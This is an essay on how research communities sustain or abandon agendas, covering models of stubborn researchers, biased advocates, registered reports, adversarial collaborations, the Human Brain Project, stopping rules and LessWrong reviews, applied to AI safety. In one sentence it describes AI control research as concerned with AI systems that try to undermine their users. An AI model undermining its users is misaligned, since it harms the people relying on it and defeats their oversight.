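A flexible researcher who starts with α = β = 2 expects a success rate of 50%. After three successes in ten trials, she expects 5/14, or 36%. A stubborn colleague who starts with α = β = 200 sees the same ten trials and expects 203/410, or 49.5%. If both think the rival method works 45% of the time, the flexible researcher switches to it and the stubborn one carries on. If everyone switches, nobody collects more evidence about the abandoned method, so nobody can discover that the early results were unlucky.

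Zollman's model used settings that made misleading results very likely. The better method worked 50% of the time and the worse one 49.9%, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. With that many trials, chance typically shifts the measured success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the real difference between the methods.

Groups of flexible researchers did better if each member heard from only a few others, because a run of unlucky results could not mislead everyone at once, but groups of very stubborn researchers did best if everyone saw all the results. Stubborn groups did badly when members heard from only a few colleagues, since many of these groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs disagreement that lasts long enough for researchers to test the options but eventually ends.

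Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried models of this kind with a much wider range of settings. They found that restricting communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the methods. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials a round, the benefit was less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time and the other 50%, and it had disappeared by the point where the better method worked 52.5% of the time. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed several of Zollman's other assumptions and also found that the effect of communication depends heavily on context.

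These criticisms concern communication and largely don't weaken the case for stubbornness. Rosenstock and her colleagues thought a period of varied beliefs was important in all the models they discussed, and they suggested stubborn researchers as a better way to get it than keeping researchers from seeing one another's results. They also suggested having researchers deliberately explore less promising options and requiring more data before a field settles a question. But their explanation probably limits the value of stubbornness too. When data are plentiful and one method is clearly better, groups seldom choose the wrong one, so stubborn members have little to correct.

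*Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) describes similar models in which researchers resist evidence against their current beliefs. Some resistance may help the group, but too much prevents researchers from abandoning bad beliefs and keeps the group divided.

In Zollman's model, researchers always work on the method they believe is better, so only a stubborn belief can keep them on an unpopular method. Real researchers can also work on a method they doubt. *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* argues that the models at best support being steadfast about what to work on, and don't justify holding on to a belief when equally competent colleagues disagree. An originator who gives an agenda a one in five chance of working, and commits ten years to it anyway, keeps work on it going just as well as one who says it is bound to work.

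### Advocates who never update or who pick their evidence

Zollman's stubborn researchers eventually change their minds. The one who started with α = β = 200 would lower her estimate to 43% after 1,000 trials with 400 successes. Holman and Bruner, in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, added a member whose bias no evidence can shift. That one member was enough to keep a community of honest researchers from ever settling on the truth. One of the two solutions they explored was letting researchers choose whom to trust. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, well-connected groups also did better than sparse ones in this model, presumably because honest results could outweigh the biased ones.

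An advocate can mislead people outside the field without influencing anyone in it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a strategy that the tobacco industry used from the 1950s. In the model, scientists test a new method that is slightly better than the old one. Policy makers run no tests, start out sceptical of the new method, and hear from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who passes on only the real results that make the new method look worse.

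Suppose a new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and the old one 50%, and each study tests the new one on ten patients. By chance, about 26% of studies will record fewer than five successes and make the new treatment look worse. Out of twenty studies, the propagandist will have about five to pass on. Somebody who reads all twenty will probably reach the right conclusion, but somebody who reads only two or three and then receives the propagandist's five may not.

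Under a wide range of settings, the scientists in the model agreed on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. The propagandist was less successful when policy makers listened to more of the scientists. Weatherall and his colleagues also tested a propagandist who pays for new studies and publishes only the favourable ones. This strategy also worked, but often less well than selecting from other people's honest research.

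An originator who tells donors about every success and leaves out the failures gives them a biased sample, even if the originator is sincere and each announcement is true. Specialists who see all the results can know that an agenda is in trouble long before its funders do.

### What an advocate's word is worth

Donors and policy makers can partly protect themselves by considering who is speaking. They can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weight to give an advocate's claim that an agenda works, if they estimate how likely that advocate would be to say so when it does work and when it doesn't.

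Suppose you think an agenda has a 30% chance of working. A neutral reporter would say "it works" 80% of the time if the agenda works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. An advocate would say so 95% of the time if it works and 70% of the time if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for anyone who leans towards good news.

If 300 of 1,000 such agendas work, the advocate says "it works" of 285 of them and of 490 of the 700 that don't work. So 285 of the 775 agendas the advocate endorses, or 37%, work. The neutral reporter says "it works" of 240 agendas that work and 140 that don't, so 240 of the 380 endorsed, or 63%, work. The table gives the chance that an agenda works after each kind of report, if the chance before the report was 30%.

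| Report | From a neutral reporter | From the advocate |
|---|---|---|
| "It works" | 63% | 37% |
| "It fails" | 10% | 7% |

The advocate's praise hardly changes the estimate, but the advocate's admission of failure counts for slightly more than the neutral reporter's, which is why admissions against interest get extra weight. However, the advocate praises 490 of the 700 failed agendas, while the neutral reporter correctly identifies 560 of them as failures. A field that waits for originators to report failure will get reliable reports but miss most of the failures.

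The extra weight given to an advocate's admission of failure also depends on the advocate rarely disowning an agenda that works. In the example, this happens 5% of the time. If it happened 15% of the time, perhaps because the advocate is pessimistic or benefits from bad news, an admission would lower the estimated chance that the agenda works only to about 18%, and the neutral reporter's word would count for more. MIRI's 2020 announcement, which suited its wider message, may be such a case.

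Adding more advocates may not add much evidence. If ten advocates formed their opinions independently and all said the agenda works, a listener's estimate that it does would rise from 30% to 90%. But colleagues who share an agenda usually also share data, funders and students, so ten endorsements from one circle may provide little more evidence than one. A listener who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

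Advocates can make their praise more informative by giving it less often. If this advocate endorsed only 30% of failed agendas instead of 70%, hearing them say "it works" would raise the estimate to 58%, nearly as much as hearing it from the neutral reporter. Listeners have reason to assume a lower rate like this when an originator has publicly written off a disappointing project before.

### When commitment starts to do harm

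In all these models, commitment helps as long as several approaches have committed backers and people can see everyone's results. It starts to do harm when one approach controls something the others need.

If the flagship's backers secure funding for seven of the ten posts in the earlier example, B has only three people, which is too few, and the field's chance of success falls back to 70% however devoted those three are. Backers who control hiring have the same effect more slowly, as critics of string theory feared. Advocates do a different kind of damage when they control reporting. Psychotherapy trials suggest that people who prefer a method tend to find in its favour, so if they are the only ones who test it, funders will hear from advocates and from nobody like the neutral reporter.

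A field can also get variety without relying on anyone's overconfidence. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many mechanisms improve groups' solutions by keeping several alternatives under consideration for a while. Kitcher imagined a ruler who could assign researchers to approaches. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving is close to such a ruler, and could pay four people to work on B while telling everybody that A is more likely to succeed. But a misjudgement by that one funder would then affect the whole field.

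### What the models leave out

Kitcher assumed that people can recognise a correct answer when they have it, and the researchers in Zollman's model can count their successes. In practice, the backers of an agenda that underdelivers often disagree about whether it has failed. The models also start with a fixed list of options, but real researchers often find new ones while working on something that disappoints them. For example, the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found led to a new design for debate. The models also leave out the harm that people can suffer when a method is relied on before it is ready, as happened to patients in gene therapy.

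For AI safety, the most important omission from these models is a deadline. The researchers in Zollman's model had up to 10,000 rounds to reach agreement. In one comparison by Rosenstock and her colleagues, groups of 100 who shared everything found the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Groups whose members each heard from only two neighbours always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. If each round took a month, the first groups would need 20 months and the second about 165 years.

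A deadline can also reverse the advice to divide the work. Suppose six people on approach A would have only a 50% chance of finishing in time, while ten would still have 70%, and B's chance remains 30%. Splitting the group now gives a 65% chance that at least one approach succeeds (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), which is less than 70%, so the field should put everyone on A. The deadline changes the advice only because the extra four people make A faster. In the original example, they didn't improve A's chance, and a deadline that left the chances unchanged would be no reason to abandon B. So anyone who argues that time is too short for a second approach needs evidence that more people would speed up the first.

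## Procedures that make a shortfall easier to admit

Most of the scientists in Rohrer's survey who had lost confidence in one of their own findings kept quiet about it, usually because they weren't sure enough to speak up. Some research communities have tried to make admission less of a personal decision by agreeing beforehand on what would count as a disappointing result, or by letting someone other than the originator judge the result.

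### Registered reports

Journals usually decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results. Researchers with a disappointing result therefore have a reason to leave it unpublished, or to keep reanalysing the data until they find a more favourable one. In a registered report, reviewers assess the question and the methods before anyone collects data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and over 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

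*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is generous for psychology, and a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. Even if every hypothesis were true, we'd expect only 80% of studies to support their hypotheses. We'd expect 44% if about half of the hypotheses were true (0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.44).

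But researchers may choose this format for ideas they already doubt. Many registered reports repeat an earlier study, often because somebody suspects its result was wrong. That would lower the share of positive results even if the journal's promise had no effect. These repeated studies probably aren't the whole explanation, because only about half of the reports that tested a new idea supported it. *Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons with smaller gaps (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). Those comparisons also included studies whose authors had posted a plan without any promise from a journal.

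Registered reports don't seem to make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports alongside ordinary papers on similar topics. The researchers thought the registered reports were more rigorous and equally novel.

The originator of an agenda can easily avoid this commitment, because a registered report covers only one study and nobody has to register the study that could undermine the agenda. AI safety researchers seem to hardly use the format. In 2020 a NeurIPS workshop tried reviewing machine-learning proposals before the results were known, but the big conferences still judge finished papers. DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes would have suited a registered report, since the team knew beforehand which method it hoped would win.

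### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" for an experiment that scientists with opposing views design together. Consciousness research needed this kind of experiment. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that, in a survey of more than 400 experiments, a study's design alone was largely enough to predict which theory it would support.

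The Cogitate Consortium tested two of the best-known theories of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain is crucial to this broadcast. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network towards the back of the brain.

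*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which supporters of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the predictions, and on what would count as passing or failing, before they saw the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw particular targets. The researchers scanned most participants from outside the head, but 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

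Neutral teams were supposed to collect and analyse the data, but the separation wasn't complete. The project's website, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Melanie Boly, an advocate of Tononi's theory, as a lead investigator at one of the electrode sites.

| What the researchers looked for | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
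|---|---|---|
| Where they could detect what a person was seeing | Best at the back: found | At the front: found for the type of picture, but mostly not for the way it faced |
| How long the activity lasted | As long as the picture stayed: found for its type, but not for the way it faced | One burst when the picture appeared and another when it vanished: only the first found |
| Which areas worked in step | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture stayed: not found | The front and more specialised areas, briefly: not found by the agreed measure, but found by another |

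The missing second burst is hard to explain away. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain recorded the predicted pattern, and the same analysis did find it at ten electrodes elsewhere. It is less certain that Tononi's theory failed, because that test depended on early visual areas, where the patients had only 12 electrodes in total.

Neither side gave up its theory. Boly suggested that the missing synchrony might come from the sparse sampling, and Dehaene suspected that people's minds had wandered before the pictures vanished. Kahneman had warned the project's leaders to expect this, because in his experience adversaries quickly find clever ways to explain awkward results.

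Ferrante and colleagues also recognized that a theorist could respond to a failed prediction by revising the anatomy and keeping the theory. Nobody could directly test the underlying mathematics, so the team tested where and when each theory predicted brain activity. In Lakatos's terms, both sides had put their protective belts of auxiliary assumptions at risk, but not their hard cores. The two sides had agreed on which results would challenge a theory, but not on what its supporters would then give up.

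A harsh quarrel followed the experiment. When the team presented its results in New York in June 2023, it scored the theories in red and green on a big screen, and Tononi's got more green. In September, 124 researchers published an open letter that called his theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. Zimmer (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter and has pioneered a theory of his own, had already given the paper a negative review for Nature. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact". Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), a commentary by a researcher in the field, calls the pseudoscience charge unwarranted but also finds fault with the defence.

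The best argument for the procedure is that it informs onlookers. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Zimmer that the most one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". Lau doubted that even this had happened. The first experiment took seven years from the planning meeting to publication. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

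The New York event also settled a bet, which is a much cheaper kind of test. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who now supports Tononi's theory, had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years scientists would find the brain activity that underlies consciousness. They hadn't, and Koch paid him in wine. A bet with a deadline is hard to reinterpret, though Koch could concede this one without giving up any theory.

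In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of adversarial collaboration on how dangerous AI is. It brought together people who feared an AI catastrophe and people who thought one very unlikely, but their forecasts barely moved after weeks of discussion. Nobody seems to have run a full adversarial collaboration on a flagship safety method, although the argument between Marks and Nanda over sparse autoencoders would be a good place to start.

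### Outside review with power over money

The Human Brain Project shows what critics can do when the originator of an idea doesn't want it tested. In 2013 the European Commission chose the neuroscientist Henry Markram to lead the project, which was worth up to €1 billion. Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says* describes the aim as building a computer model of the brain, down to individual cells, within ten years.

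The dispute began when the project's three-member executive committee, led by Markram, decided to cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour. In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter attacking the project's science and management. *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong and How to Fix It* (Theil, 2015) reports that more than 800 people eventually signed. The signatories threatened a boycott, which was serious because the project was meant to unite European neuroscience. The Commission was still evaluating plans for the larger second phase when the letter appeared.

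Markram agreed to mediation. A committee of 27 scientists examined both sides' arguments, and all but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brain Program Mired in Crisis* reports that they found Markram sat on every body that made, carried out or supervised the project's decisions, and also appointed members of the management team. In February 2015 the project's board voted to disband the executive committee, and a 22-member board took over its decisions. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* reports that the mediators also recommended restoring the research the executive committee had cut.

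This correction came less than two years after the launch, which is quick for big science. But new management doesn't necessarily change the research. Zachary Mainen, one of the complainants, said afterwards that it wasn't clear what practical effect the new board would have, or whether anyone would carry out the scientific recommendations (Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*).

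The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed maps of the brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS and many papers, but no simulation of a human brain. It fell far short of Markram's promise but did better against the more modest aims that replaced his. Those aims may have kept the project from spending the whole decade on the original one.

The critics had interests too, since many of them worked in the kind of neuroscience the committee had cut. They won mainly on governance and didn't have to prove that the simulation would fail, so the project could change course without anyone admitting that the original goal had been unrealistic.

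The funder's power made the difference. Orkin and Motulsky's panel had no such power over gene therapy companies, and Redwood's outside critics had none over Redwood's grants. The clearest recent case of a funder using this power in AI safety is ARIA's own decision to cancel its machine-learning track.

### Stopping rules and baselines

A funder can avoid such a fight by deciding at the start when a project should end. This is much harder to decide later, as the psychologist Barry Staw showed in 1976. He asked business students to play a manager and choose which of two company divisions should get extra research money. He then told them how that division had performed and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. When somebody else had made the choice, students gave the failing division only about $9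 million.

No real money was at stake, and a manager who made the first decision might have had good reasons to persist. In 1992, Staw and Itamar Simonson tested some remedies. People put less into a failing product if they had first set a minimum target and said they would change course if they missed it. They also put in less if they were judged on how they made the decision instead of on how it turned out.

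Some research funders also set tests of progress in advance. George Heilmeier, who ran the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, expected each proposal to name midterm and final "exams" that would show whether the work was succeeding. ARPA-E, a later agency for energy research, writes milestones into its agreements and can stop paying a team that misses them. It's hard to say how much these rules contribute to either agency's success, because both also pick unusual projects and give their managers a lot of freedom.

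The value of a stopping rule depends on how good its test is. Suppose, for example, that a funder starts ten projects that each cost £1 million a year for four years, and three of them would eventually work. Without a stopping rule, the funder spends £40 million on three successes, or £13.3 million each.

Suppose 90% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones pass a test after one year. On average, 4.8 projects continue (2.7 good and 2.1 bad), and the total cost falls to £24.4 million, or about £9 million per success. But if good ideas develop slowly and only half of them pass, the funder gets 1.5 successes for £20.8 million, or about £13.9 million each, which is worse than having no rule. This is Lakatos's case for leniency towards young programmes.

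A comparison with a baseline is often a fairer early test than a fixed level of performance, because it measures only whether the new method adds anything. In 2023, for example, interpretability researchers could have committed to stop making sparse autoencoders bigger if the autoencoders' features couldn't beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data within a year.

Advocates can get around a rule of this kind by choosing a weak baseline, writing a milestone so vague that any result meets it, or arguing that circumstances have changed. They can also reanalyze the data after a trial has stopped, as Biogen did with aducanumab. Somebody without a stake in the project should therefore decide whether it has met the condition. Redwood came close to a proper rule when it announced a clear target for its injury classifier, but it set no date for giving up.

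### Scheduled retrospectives

Every year, LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, asks its readers to reassess old posts. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* explains that posts must be at least a year old so that readers can judge whether an idea proved valuable after the excitement wore off.

The forum's staff described the current rules when they opened the review of posts from 2024. A post needs two positive votes to enter a month of discussion, and at least one written review to reach the final vote. Each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses ten and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can give a vote of strength 9 to at most 11 posts.

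Some authors have used the occasion to acknowledge shortfalls in their own work. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, proposed an extension of it and wrote a year later that she hadn't made much progress on its open problems. Another author predicted that researchers would soon overtake EfficientZero, a system that learned to play video games from little practice, and later recorded that his forecast was wrong.

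A review held after one year can come too early, as the review of posts from 2023 shows. One reviewer, who had written a well-known attack on interpretability, conceded that some of his claims were now incorrect and said he had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Another reviewer called them one of the most important recent developments in the field. Both were revising their views in good faith, but the decisive comparison had not yet appeared. DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders a few months later.

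Many self-reviews are favourable. A researcher at Redwood wrote that he was very proud of the group's paper on AI control, which is about using AI systems safely even if they are trying to undermine their users. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued in his review that such work does little about the main danger. When the forum features the winning posts, it displays his objection beside the post, as it does with any critical review that gets enough votes, which is more prominence than most journals give a critic.

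Readers have pointed out that a critic who writes the first review of a weak post helps it qualify for the final vote and draws attention to it. One reader complained that the process selects the best posts but does nothing to identify popular ones that turned out to be false. Another replied that anyone can find those by comparing a post's original score with its result in the review.

That comparison would miss an agenda that its backers have quietly dropped, because people may not nominate its posts. An agenda's originators can also ignore the review. But the review gives a hesitant author a suitable place to admit a mistake, which a quarter of the scientists who had stayed silent in Rohrer's survey said they lacked. Readers can also reward candour. When Redwood's account of its injury classifier was reviewed, one reader praised the team for not trying to present its research in a positive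 light.

### Venues for negative results

Machine-learning researchers have set up special venues for experiments that didn't work, with mixed success. One journal for negative results in language processing and machine learning published only one issue, in 2008. The Association for Computational Linguistics invited such papers to its 2010 conference but received too few and did not continue. The proceedings of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results (2022) describe both attempts and report that the workshop itself had received 43 submissions. The workshop was still meeting in 2025.

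Another series, NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!*, held a workshop in 2020 for beautiful ideas that fail in practice. ICBINB (2026), a later workshop in the series, invited well-supported findings that expose the limits of language models. The 2026 call suits safety researchers who want to report that a method failed, but it also lets people publish other people's failures without reporting their own.

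*Position* (2024) calls for publishing more negative results, arguing that their absence wastes effort and creates bad incentives. Workshops do little to improve these incentives, because a workshop paper usually counts for less than a main conference paper, so an ambitious researcher still has reason to move on to something that works.

A negative result is also hard to get right. A method can fail because the idea is bad or because the team used it badly, as Redwood said of its adversarial training. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the team gave the method a fair chance, which takes more effort than checking whether a new score beats an old one.

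AI safety researchers mostly publish such results on forums, as Redwood and DeepMind did. This takes almost no resources, but someone has to be willing to write the post.

### Who has to act

| Procedure | Who has to act | Main cost | If the originator resists | Use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered report | Researchers and a journal | Delay before the study starts | Only a rival's study can go ahead | Hardly any |
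| Adversarial collaboration | Both camps and a neutral team | Years of work | It can't start | Forecasts of AI risk |
| Outside review | Critics and a funder | Disruption, and time for reviewers | Can still work if the funder acts | Little with power over money; ARIA cancelled a track itself |
| Stopping rule | A funder or team leader, before the work starts | Some good projects end early | Works if someone else controls the money | Few public examples |
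| Annual review | Forum staff and readers | Volunteers' time | Critics can write, but nobody has to answer | LessWrong, every year |
| Negative-results venue | Anyone with a result | Little money, but little prestige | Other people can publish their own tests | Forums and general workshops |

An agenda's originators know details that outsiders can learn only with their cooperation. Without it, the procedures most likely to change what happens depend on funders. AI safety has very few large funders, so a single one could have a large effect, but it would also be judging agendas that its own staff chose to support.

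A funder could avoid some of these problems by combining the procedures. It could pay for the first year of an agenda and make funding for the second depend on how the agenda compares with a baseline. The originator would help design the comparison, and an unconnected group would carry it out. The best time to propose these terms is before the first payment, when the originator is confident of passing and has no failure to explain.
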